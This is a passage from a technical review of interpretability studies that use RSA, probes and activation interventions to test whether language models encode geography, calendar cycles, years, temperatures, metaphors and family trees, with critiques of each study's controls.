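Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) applied RSA, probes and interventions in *More than Correlation* to two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They used cities from 100 countries and the prompt "The latitude and longitude of ... is", and averaged the activations over all tokens. They added the administrative district to separate cities with the same name, as in "London, Ontario", and kept local spellings such as "São Paulo". Both choices give the model clues to a city's country even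 if it hasn't learned where the city is.

For RSA, Chen and colleagues compared countries rather than cities. For each country, they ranked the others by great-circle distance and by distance between activations, then computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. The average was 0.20 to 0.21, depending on the measure of activation distance, which means the rankings put about 60% of pairs in the same order. The correlation was significant for 5 of 20 countries, compared with about one expected by chance. They call these findings "not highly robust or conclusive".

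The low number of significant results may be due more to sample size than to the models. With 99 distances per country, a tau of about 0.13 would be significant, so an average of 0.20 should have produced many more significant results. With 19 distances, the threshold is about 0.33, so the tests probably used only the 20 countries, even though the average tau covers all 100. A single permutation test on the full matrix would have been more sensitive. Controlling for continent in the same test would show whether any of the match goes beyond broad regions.

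The probes gave a clearer result. Linear probes predicted the cities' coordinates fairly well, and performance levelled off around layer 12. More flexible, nonlinear probes were consistently better than linear ones, unlike with Llama 2. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) also found higher accuracy with nonlinear probes. These models may encode location in a more complicated way, or nonlinear probes may be better at recognising countries.

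Chen and colleagues also introduced a loss function, GeoDist, that trains the probe to minimise great-circle distance and so avoids the problem at 180°. With GPT-Neo, it produced a better map, separating Chinese and Japanese cities that had overlapped when the probe minimised squared error in the raw coordinates. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the geometry of the Earth, but the improvement mainly shows that GeoDist is a better way to train a probe, because the activations were the same in both cases and only the probe's training had changed.

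### Moving a city or damaging the model?

The interventions changed an activation in small steps to move the probe's prediction towards or away from the city's true location. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on two outputs. The first was the prediction of a separate classifier, which they had trained to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. The second was GPT-Neo's next word after a prompt ending in "is located in the country of".

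| Output | Edit towards the true location | Edit away from it | Random noise | Edit towards another city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate country classifier | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls | No change | Scores shift towards the new region |
| GPT-Neo's next word | Accuracy rises by 0.0018 | Accuracy falls almost to zero | Not reported | Not reported |

The most specific finding comes from the classifier. Editing the activation for Tokyo towards the location of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea. The change was too small to alter the classifier's answer, but it went in the predicted direction, which general damage from the edit would not explain.

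Still, the classifier is separate from GPT-Neo. Its results show that a change in the middle of the model reaches the last layer, where a trained classifier can detect it, but not that GPT-Neo uses the information to choose words. Random noise is also a weak control. GPT-Neo's activations have about 2,000 dimensions, so a random change typically has only about 2% of its length along any one direction and would probably have little effect on the directions the classifier relies on. A stricter control would use a probe trained on shuffled coordinates or on another property, such as population.

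The next-word test directly examines whether the model uses this arrangement. Edits towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.0018, or about two cities in a thousand, while edits away from it lowered accuracy by 0.496, almost to zero. The small gain was statistically significant over 100 repetitions, but this shows only that it was consistent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better location information could not help much. This is hard to accept, because accuracy before the edits was only about 50%. If GPT-Neo used the location that the probe finds to choose the country, giving it the true location should have corrected many of its mistakes, but the gain was equivalent to correcting fewer than 1 in 200 of them. However, they edited only the last token of the city's name, so the other tokens could still have carried misleading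 information.

The edits themselves may explain much of the asymmetry. Suppose a linear probe with weights w predicts one coordinate, its error is e, and each edit takes a step of size η along the gradient of the squared error. The error after one step is

e′ = e(1 ∓ 2η‖w‖²)

with a minus sign for edits towards the true location and a plus sign for edits away. Edits towards the target get smaller as the error shrinks, while edits away get larger as it grows. Chen and colleagues used 80 steps. If each step changes the error by 5%, an initial error of 10° shrinks to about 0.2° in one direction and grows to about 496° in the other. The second edit has moved the activation about 50 times as far, to a longitude that doesn't exist. With GeoDist, the error cannot exceed half the Earth's circumference, but edits away from the target can still be much larger than edits towards it.

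We would therefore expect accuracy to fall when an activation is far outside its normal range, whether or not the model uses location. The fall alone cannot show whether the edit changed the city's location in the model or damaged the activation, because both would make the correct country less likely. The words GPT-Neo predicted after the edit would help to distinguish the two. If the edit changed the location, the model should name a country near the new one. If the edit damaged the activation, the model might produce unrelated words or the same few countries for every city.

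*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists edits of the same magnitude in random directions as the control for general disruption. The next-word test has no such control. General disruption may also have affected the results in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026), which tested phrases such as "two hundred miles from the city of". Copying activations between prompts with different wording had a strong effect at the end of the stated number in early layers, and a weaker, more diffuse effect at "miles from". Some copies made the output less like the target, and the paper says this may be because they disrupted basic language functions.

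### Holding the country fixed

A better test would use places in one country that share a language. Sixty French towns give 1,770 pairs, enough for a reasonably precise similarity score. The towns should have similar populations, and their names should have no words in common, so that fame and spelling cannot produce the match. Shuffling labels only within regions would show whether the activations reflect more about distance than which region each town is in. Static word vectors and the embedding of each name's last token should go through the same analysis.

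A second set could consist of places whose location differs from what their names and associations suggest, as Barenholtz recommends. Cayenne, for example, is the capital of French Guiana, so its associations are largely French, but it is much closer to Brazil than to France. If a model places Cayenne near South American cities, shared language and institutions are unlikely to be the reason.

The intervention should also stay within one country and aim at a particular place. An edit that moves Lyon towards Lille should change the model's answers about the region and the nearest border, but not about the country or the population. Edits of the same length in random directions, or along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates, should not have this effect. The most informative edit would move Lyon only halfway to Lille, to a point close to Troyes, which is in a different region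 from either city. The model's answers should then fit Troyes if it uses a map, but should be a mixture of answers that fit Lyon and answers that fit Lille if it only has features for regions.

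## Do months, years and temperatures form the circles and lines one would expect, and why?

Months, years and temperatures have simpler reference structures than cities because a single number gives each item's position. The researcher still has to decide whether the scale is a circle or a line. December and January are 1 month apart on a circle and 11 months apart on a line, so this choice determines whether their representations should be among the most similar or the least similar.

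### A circle or a line?

On a circle, the distance d between two months is the number of steps the shorter way round, which is at most 6. Distances between activations are usually measured in a straight line, though, so they would cut across the circle even if a model arranged the months perfectly. On a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance is 2 sin(πd/12).

| Pair | Distance on a line | Distance around the circle | Straight-line distance across the circle |
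|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| January–April | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| January–July | 6 | 6 | 2.00 |
| January–October | 9 | 3 | 1.41 |
| January–December | 11 | 1 | 0.52 |

Measuring straight across the circle compresses the long distances, so months six apart are only about four times as far from each other as adjacent months, but the order of the distances stays the same. Rank-based RSA therefore treats the last two columns as the same reference, and it can still distinguish a circle from a line.

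However, the line and the circle give the same distance for 51 of the 66 pairs of months, and differ only for the 15 pairs that are more than six months apart on the line. A model that placed the months on a straight line would still have a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the circle, which a permutation test would almost certainly find significant. The researcher therefore has to compare how well both references fit the same activations.

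Days of the week are harder to test because seven days form only 21 pairs. Of the 5,040 ways to assign the days to positions on a circle, 14 leave every pairwise distance unchanged, so the p-value from a permutation test cannot fall below 1/360.

### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral

The best-known evidence for circles comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main directions of variation.

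In GPT-2, one group of autoencoder features formed a circle of weekdays in calendar order, another formed a circle of months, and a third formed an arc of the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles of days and months. The order is informative because the autoencoder receives no information about the calendar, and there are 360 ways to order seven days around a circle and about 20 million ways to order twelve months.

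Engels and colleagues also tested whether such a circle is one two-dimensional feature or two separate features plotted together. They measured how much the two coordinates depend on each other however the axes are rotated, and how often the points fall in a narrow band, which would suggest a mixture of simpler features. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three calendar groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two measures combined.

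The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions of variation within a group. The first direction reflected how strongly the group was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone. An activation for "March" also contains everything outside the group. These results therefore do not show how well whole activations match a circle, and RSA on whole activations could give a low score even if the circle is perfect. The flat plots also leave out some of the shape. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's days and months in three dimensions, the rings bent up and down in the third dimension.

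### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested this with calendar arithmetic, in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday problems correct, of 49 | Month problems correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a circle in the activations doesn't mean the model can calculate with it.

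In Mistral and Llama, they changed the activation of the day or month in the prompt. They first reduced the activations to their five main directions and trained a linear probe to map the reduced activations to a circle, with day α at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the prompt asked for two days after Monday and they moved Monday to Thursday, the model should answer Saturday.

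In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a word) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely as the original. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

With five weights per coordinate, the probe can place seven days close to almost any seven positions, so its fit alone is not evidence of a circle. Engels and colleagues addressed this problem well by repeating the test with the plane that the autoencoder had found, and the advantage of the new answer was still 2.01. That plane also transferred better to other layers than the probe did. At layer 6, it gave an advantage of 2.32, while the probe trained at layer 8 gave none.

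The intervention shows that the model reads the day from this plane, but not that it adds by moving round the circle. A model that converted each day's position in the plane to a number and then did ordinary addition would respond to the intervention in the same way.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month is six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. It uses the same features for other addition tasks. The model does represent the months on a circle, but it doesn't use that circle for the calculation.

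### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the positions between them may represent times between those days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the model represents time as continuous.

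Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" with 22 different hours. The time of day shifted the activation round the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the weekdays.

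When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation of "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in the early–late direction, outside the ring's plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore has a direction for the time of day that is separate from the ring.

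Sentences that leave the day uncertain do not produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the day became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when one day was certain.

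Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activations and its output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. An earlier study found smooth changes, but it intervened close to the output, where little processing remains. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

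This is convincing for weekdays, but part of the staircase comes from the words for the days themselves, since its steps became smaller when Gupta and colleagues excluded those words from the output. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, so colours or years could behave differently. RSA cannot distinguish seven separate states from a continuous ring, because it only uses the distances among the seven days and would give both the same score.

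They took thousands of excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and found that activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, which means that the surrounding text mostly shifts all seven days together. RSA can therefore avoid most of this scatter by comparing the days in the same sentences.

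### Years on a curve

Years do not repeat, so their reference structure is a line, but in GPT-2 their activations form a bent line. Modell and colleagues took the activations that Engels and colleagues had extracted for the years 1900 to 1999, connected each one to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured how far each year was from 1900 along these connections. The resulting order had a Spearman correlation of over 0.99 with the true order.

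Bending a line changes the straight-line distances between its points. Suppose a model spaces the years of a century evenly round 300° of a circle. 1900 and 1999 are then only 60° apart, about as close as 1900 and 1920. The years are in perfect order along the curve, but RSA with straight-line distances would give a Spearman's rho of about 0.93. Rho stays high because few pairs of years are almost a century apart. It would be lower for a curve that folds back on itself several times.

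Modell and colleagues worked out when distances along such a curve match real distances. They assume that each value of the feature, such as a year, corresponds to one point on the curve, and that nearby values have nearby points. They also assume that for values close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance d between them:

cosine similarity = g(d²), where g falls as d grows

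For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Two identical values have a cosine similarity of 1, so for a small d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², in which g′(0) is negative. Putting this into the first expression gives

straight-line distance ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Because the factor in front of d is the same everywhere on the curve, and any longer path is a chain of such small steps, the path's length along the curve is this factor times the true distance. The straight line between its ends can be much shorter.

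Cosine similarity therefore only needs to reflect distance between nearby items. A researcher who finds a modest RSA score for a scale such as years should repeat the analysis with distances measured along a nearest-neighbour graph. If the score rises sharply, the model represents the scale as a curved line. The graph needs closely spaced items, so this method works for a set of a hundred years but not for the seven days of the week.

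Modell and colleagues also suggest why bending might be useful. Later layers can easily compute weighted sums of an activation's values. If the years lay on a straight line, such a sum could only rise or fall steadily with the year, but on a curve through several dimensions it can also peak in the middle, which would let the model pick out a decade such as the 1940s.

### Why would months form a circle?

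In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive these shapes from how often words occur near each other. They start with static word vectors, which depend only on such counts. If P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities, the counts enter through

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j) ≈ log(P_ij / P_i P_j)

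The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information from the study of colour words. Training word vectors is approximately the same as finding the leading eigenvectors of M, which are the patterns across words that account for most of the matrix. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word's vector.

Suppose that M_ij for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same value as February and April, or as December and February. Each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves.

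To see why, let c(d) be the value for two months d steps apart, and multiply the row for month i by a cosine wave with a period of one year. With d running once round the year, the result is

Σ c(d) cos(2π(i + d)/12) = cos(2πi/12) · Σ c(d) cos(2πd/12)

Expanding the cosine on the left also produces sine terms, but those for d steps forwards and d steps backwards cancel because c is the same in both directions. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the month, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. The two leading coordinates of month i are therefore proportional to cos(2πi/12) and sin(2πi/12), which places the months on a circle.

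The circle can dominate strongly. For example, if c falls evenly from 3 for a month with itself to −3 for months half a year apart, the two yearly waves each have an eigenvalue of 14.9 and together account for 83% of the sum of all the eigenvalues. The next largest eigenvalue is 2.0, for waves that repeat every four months.

The other waves bend the circle. In Wikipedia, the values for months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, and in theory, the half-yearly waves then have at least a quarter of the variance of the yearly ones. This produces the saddle shape that appears when researchers plot months in three dimensions. The bending does not harm RSA if the vectors have enough dimensions. The squared distance between two months is then 2(c(0) − c(d)), which rises with d as long as c falls. Rank-based RSA against a circle would therefore give a perfect score, because the counts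 themselves already have the order of a circle.

### Years, states and large models

Years do not wrap around, since 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours. Their eigenvectors are still waves, but do not complete whole cycles between the first year and the last. The theory predicts an open, rippled curve, and Karkada and colleagues found one in word vectors trained on Wikipedia. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the counts no longer depend only on the interval between years.

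The same account explains why linear probes can recover dates from a curve. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each added wave improves the approximation. According to the theory, the squared error falls as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe may use. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many coordinates for years and four times as many for places. Because a probe can approximate straight lines from curves, a successful probe for latitude and longitude is no evidence that the model has a flat map.

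For places, Karkada and colleagues tested the 48 contiguous US states. They assumed that how often two states occur together depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. These vary slowly across the country, for example from east to west. Word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, all had similar patterns. The match is less exact than for months, because states are unevenly spaced and the researchers chose the distance model's two constants by eye.

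The months and years in Gemma 2 2B also look much like the theory's curves. This is a fairly demanding test, because Karkada and colleagues estimated the curves from word counts in Wikipedia, not from Gemma's activations. But they compared the shapes in plots, so it is hard to say how close the match is. RSA between the predicted and actual distances would measure this.

Gemma's activations also contain patterns that the theory leaves out. The strongest pattern for state names separates two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues set it aside. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. May is out of place on the circle of months in static word vectors because "may" is also a verb, and the same happens in Gemma when "May" appears alone. When "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", it moves to its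 proper place over successive layers.

### Removing the link between months

If the circle came only from how often months occur together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table of counts, setting every month–month entry to the value expected by chance, although they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. The edit changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The similarities between the new vectors came close to the original values of the erased entries.

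Their explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In their model, each word has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. Averaging over the year, how often two words occur together depends only on the interval between their favourite times. The whole table of seasonal words is then circulant, and the months are a small part of it. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing a fixed number of entries hardly affects them when there are thousands of such words.

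Because the vectors have 1,000 dimensions, fewer than the number of words, they can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the season is one of them. With as many dimensions as words, they could reproduce the erased entries exactly, and the theory would no longer predict a circle.

Karkada and colleagues checked this by building vectors from a tiny table of only the 12 months and a few other words, again without any month–month information. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This difference would be expected if the season is what matters.

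### Do water words match temperatures?

Months and seasons often appear in the same sentences. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model also gives the same arrangement to two sets of terms that share little except an order. They compared 18 water words, such as "ice", "cool water" and "steam", with numeric temperatures in Gemma 2 2B. For example, "icy water" corresponds to 1 °C and "boiling water" to 100 °C.

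For each term, they averaged the activations over 72 short texts that expressed it and subtracted the average over similar texts that did not. The texts about water contained no numeric temperatures, and those about temperatures did not mention water. They then computed 49 "moves" within each set. A move is the difference between two vectors, always from colder to warmer. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They used RSA to compare the cosine distances among the water moves with those among the temperature moves.

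At layer 10, Spearman's rho was 0.62 for both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Cowley and colleagues estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling which word went with which temperature. For Celsius, the shuffles averaged 0.31, and 5% exceeded 0.41. None of the 5,000 shuffles reached the real score.

The shuffled scores are high because many moves have a word in common. The moves from icy to warm water and from icy to boiling water both subtract the vector for icy water, so they point in partly similar directions. For three unrelated vectors of equal length, two moves with the same start have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and two moves that follow one another, such as icy to warm and warm to boiling, have a similarity of −0.5. About a fifth of the 1,176 pairs of moves share a word in one of these ways. The same pairs share an endpoint on the temperature side whichever temperature each word gets,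 so the two matrices always agree to some extent.

Ordinary RSA on the vectors themselves avoids this problem. It gave a rho of 0.33 for Celsius and 0.48 for Fahrenheit at the same layer, with shuffled scores centred on zero. Both results are significant, so the match is real, but 0.33 reflects its strength better than 0.62 does.

The two sets match in arrangement but hardly at all in direction. A water move and its temperature counterpart had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07, so they were nearly at right angles. Shepard and Chipman had this kind of match in arrangement in mind, and a search for one "hotter" direction common to both sets would have missed it.

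The result does not show that either set forms a straight line. On a straight line, all moves from colder to warmer would point the same way, with a cosine similarity of 1. The average was 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. Eighteen unrelated vectors would average about 0.04, so the water moves share some common direction, but not much. Cowley and colleagues think both sets are curved. Noise, or differences between the words that have nothing to do with temperature, would also lower these figures.

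Broad groups could also explain part of the match. The water words divide into frozen, liquid and gas, while the Celsius temperatures divide into those with a minus sign, those with one or two digits and those with three. The minus sign cannot be the whole explanation, because the score was the same with the matching Fahrenheit temperatures, none of which is negative. The number of digits could still contribute, since boiling water and steam have three-digit temperatures on both scales. A partial correlation that controls for the number of digits would test this.

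### From temperature to metaphor

Cowley and colleagues used the same method on three common metaphors. In "importance is size", "tiny" corresponds to "negligible" and "enormous" to "crucial". In "argument is war", "attack" corresponds to "criticise", and in "ideas are food", "digest" corresponds to "comprehend". Every word appeared only in its literal sense. All three metaphors scored above chance at all four layers tested in Gemma.

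They also compared five professions with six matching roles each, so that a doctor corresponds to a lawyer and a patient to a client. Only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions had a significant correlation. These results illustrate why a raw score means little. Medicine and law had a rho of 0.84, far higher than for water and temperature, but p was 0.15. With only six roles, almost every move shares a role with many others, and shuffled labels often score just as high.

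The evidence is strongest for ordered scales. Temperature and "importance is size" also scored above chance in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, and mostly did so with ordinary RSA too. "Argument is war" replicated in both larger models with moves, but ordinary RSA showed no effect in Gemma or OLMo. The result for "ideas are food" was fragile. At one layer in Gemma, it lost significance when Cowley and colleagues removed one pair of words whose vectors had failed a quality check.

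They suggest that models arrange related sets alike because this makes comparisons easy, but they did not test this by intervening on the activations. Word co-occurrence counts could provide a simpler explanation. If "tiny" and "negligible" both occur with words for small amounts, and "enormous" and "crucial" with words for large ones, the two scales would get similar arrangements whether or not the model compares them. Running the same analysis on static word vectors would show how much of the match requires a language model.

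### Does an origin in text count against knowledge of the world?

One can argue that if a table of word counts is enough to produce a circle of months, finding the circle in a language model is no evidence of anything more than word counts. Static word vectors also did about as well as BERT on colours and explained half of the variance in the locations of places. GPT-2 has a circle of months but cannot correctly answer which month comes four months after January. Where text and calendar disagree, the static vectors match the text, as the kinks in the line of years at the world wars show. Barenholtz makes a similar argument about maps.

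The other answer is that the world causes this pattern in the counts. People write about skiing in December because much of the northern hemisphere has snow then, so a model that learns the pattern has learned something about the seasons. All knowledge is acquired by some causal route, and text is in principle no worse a route than sight. The experiment with the erased entries supports this view, because the order of the months could be recovered from what people do at different times of year. Karkada and colleagues even call the colour wheel inside language models "a form of perceptual grounding".

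The two answers partly address different questions. The second is right that the activations contain information about the world, wherever that information came from. But the first is right that we can't tell from the shape alone what the model can do with it. Llama, for example, has the circle and answers almost every question about months correctly, but seems to do the sums without using the circle.

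RSA cannot distinguish an explanation based on word counts from one based on the calendar when both predict the same circle, so researchers need to test cases where the predictions differ. For example, January is a summer month in Sydney, but in most English text it is associated with winter. A researcher could put month names into sentences about Sydney and into otherwise identical sentences about London, then measure how close each month's activation is to those of "beach" and "snow". If the activations reflect only overall word counts, January should stay near "snow" in both sets of sentences. If the model combines the month with the place, January should move towards "beach" in the Sydney sentences, and July should move towards "snow".

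## Are family members and categories arranged in language models as a tree?

Relatives and categories branch, unlike months and temperatures, which have an order. A grandmother can have several children with children of their own, and animals divide into birds, fish and other groups. The obvious reference structure is path length, the number of steps between two items along the tree. Few researchers have scored a language model against it, and most have instead tested directions in the activations or compared models with one another.

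### Steps, generations and surnames

Path length gives the same distance to some very different relationships.

| Pair | Path length | Generation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1 | 1 |
| Siblings | 2 | 0 |
| Grandparent and grandchild | 2 | 2 |
| Aunt or uncle and niece or nephew | 3 | 1 |
| First cousins | 4 | 0 |

Suppose Ann has a son, Ben, and a daughter, Carol, who each have two children. Ben and his children have Ann's surname, while Carol and her children have her husband's. Excluding spouses, the family has seven people, who form 21 pairs. If a model represented only surnames, its distances between people would have a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with path length in the family tree. If it represented only generations, the correlation would be −0.43, because cousins are the farthest apart in the tree but belong to the same generation.

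A researcher who tests only path length could therefore mistake an encoding of surnames for a family tree, or miss a perfect encoding of generations. It is better to compute all three matrices, compare their scores on the same people, and use partial correlation to see what path length adds to the other two.

Families are also not strictly trees, because each child has two parents. Carol's husband is two steps from Ann if marriage counts as a step, but three if the only route is through his children. Path length also doesn't distinguish ancestors from descendants. The distances from Ann to Ben to Ben's son are the same in either direction, so even a perfect score would not show that the model represents who descends from whom.

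### Fitting a tree into ordinary space

Straight-line distances cannot exactly match path lengths in a tree. A parent with three children is one step from each of them, and the children are two steps from one another. The parent must therefore be exactly halfway between any two of the children. This would place the third child directly opposite both of the others, so those two would have to be in the same place, even though they should be two steps apart.

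Squared distances solve the problem. Give every parent–child link its own direction, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Put Ann at the origin and everyone else at the sum of the links that lead down to them. When one person's vector is subtracted from another's, the links above their nearest common ancestor cancel, which leaves only the links on the path between them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

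‖v_i − v_j‖² = number of links between i and j

This arrangement takes one dimension per link, or six for Ann's family. Rank-based RSA would give it a perfect score. With Pearson's correlation, the researcher should square the model's distances first.

Recording who descends from whom takes only two dimensions, however large the tree. Each person's coordinates are their positions in two lists of the family. The first list goes through the tree from left to right, with parents before their children and each branch finished before the next begins. The second follows the same rules but takes the branches from right to left. Person A descends from person B exactly when A comes after B in both lists. However, the distances between these points are quite different from path lengths in the tree.

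### The Kennedy family

In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) trained small networks to predict who descends from whom in the Kennedy family, and found an arrangement like this. In two dimensions, each person's descendants lay inside a wedge that opened from that person. Of 200 networks with different starting weights, 123 learned all the training examples. In 57 of these (46%), a standard wedge predicted descent with at least 99% accuracy after a nearly linear adjustment of the points. The share was 65% for the Rothschild family and 86% for the Nehru–Gandhi family.

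They then asked large language models whether one Kennedy was a given relative of another, and took the activation at the last token of the first person's name. In a second version, the prompt described a synthetic family with the same structure as the Kennedys, in sentences such as "Paul is a parent of John".

They used CKA to compare the models with one another. For the Kennedys, the models' activations were most alike in the early and middle layers, and models of similar size resembled each other more. They also included the synthetic family when comparing activations a third of the way through the layers, and found groups of similar models there, such as most of the Llama models.

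High similarity between models does not show that they arrange family members as a tree. All the models were given the same names, so two of them could have a CKA of 1 because both group people by surname or fame. However, two models that both match the tree closely must also resemble each other. Because CKA is a cosine, two models that each had a CKA of 0.9 with the family tree would have a CKA of at least 0.62 with each other. Baek and colleagues do not report a score against tree distance for either family.

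They came closest by fitting a map from Llama-3.1-70B's activations, reduced to ten dimensions, to the points in the small networks. They kept only the part of the Kennedy tree on which the model was accurate. For both families, the small networks' decoders were more accurate with the mapped activations than with random vectors. Random vectors are a fair control for the flexibility of the map, but not for generation. Descendants always belong to a later generation, so activations that encode only generation would also beat random vectors.

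The models' strongest direction of variation often reflected gender, and the next few contained some information about generation. A large gender component would lower an RSA score, because it moves a mother closer to her aunt and farther from her son. Baek and colleagues could not work out how the networks handle relations such as uncle or brother-in-law, which the language models also answered badly without written reasoning. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) found that three of four newer models solved over 96% of kinship problems written in ordinary words without visible reasoning. All four lost between 5.4 and 35.6 points when the relation terms were replaced with nonsense words, with definitions supplied.

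The synthetic family may be the more useful test, since Paul and John share no surname or public history. But the prompt names each parent and child in the same sentence, which alone could make their activations similar. Siblings and cousins need not appear in the same sentence, so running RSA only on those pairs, with the names randomly reassigned in each prompt, would show whether the model has combined the separate sentences into a tree.

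### An early comparison with knowledge graphs

A family tree is a small knowledge graph, a set of items joined by labelled relations. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared language models with a much larger knowledge graph, Wikidata. It represented Wikidata indirectly, through three sets of vectors that other researchers had trained on the graph so that connected items tend to be close together.

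After reducing the vectors to the same number of dimensions, the researchers mapped the language models' vectors for 16,000 common words onto the graph's vectors using only rotation, reflection and scaling. They then tested the map on 4,000 other words. With an OpenAI embedding model and one set of graph vectors, the correct item was among the 50 nearest for 65% of common words, compared with 1.25% by chance. The figure was 47% for places and 33% for people's names. Larger models generally did better, though a more flexible map sometimes did worse with the largest ones.

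They also ran RSA and report a similar trend with model size. But they compared the two lists of distances by cosine without first subtracting each list's mean. Because all distances are positive, this gives high scores even to unrelated spaces. If the standard deviation of the distances in each space is a fifth of their mean, two unrelated lists would have a cosine of about 0.96.

The retrieval results of Christiansen and colleagues show that the two spaces share a good deal of structure. They do not show that this structure is a tree, because Wikidata mixes categories with birthplaces, occupations and many other relations. Christiansen and colleagues also believe their results settle the debate over whether language models understand language, which is much too strong a claim.

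### A taxonomy of invented things

It is hard to tell why a language model represents "robin" and "sparrow" similarly, because writers call both birds, mention them together and describe them in similar ways. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight entities, with names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and teaching them to models partway through pretraining.

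The eight entities formed a balanced tree with three levels of categories. Each category had two invented properties, which all its members inherited. Two entities in the same lowest category shared six properties, two that were only in the same middle and top categories shared four, and the rest shared two. The training sentences followed 30 patterns and attached properties to entities, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", without ever naming the categories. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the text for 5,000 training steps, and the rest was the model's normal training data.

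They measured activations at one layer in each of two models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, and averaged them over several sentence patterns. In both models, the average cosine similarity between two entities rose with the depth of the category they shared. This held across three runs with different invented words. They then clustered the activations to see whether the clusters would recover the whole tree. OLMo's clusters matched it perfectly and Pythia's nearly did, but clusters from the same models before this training did not recover it.

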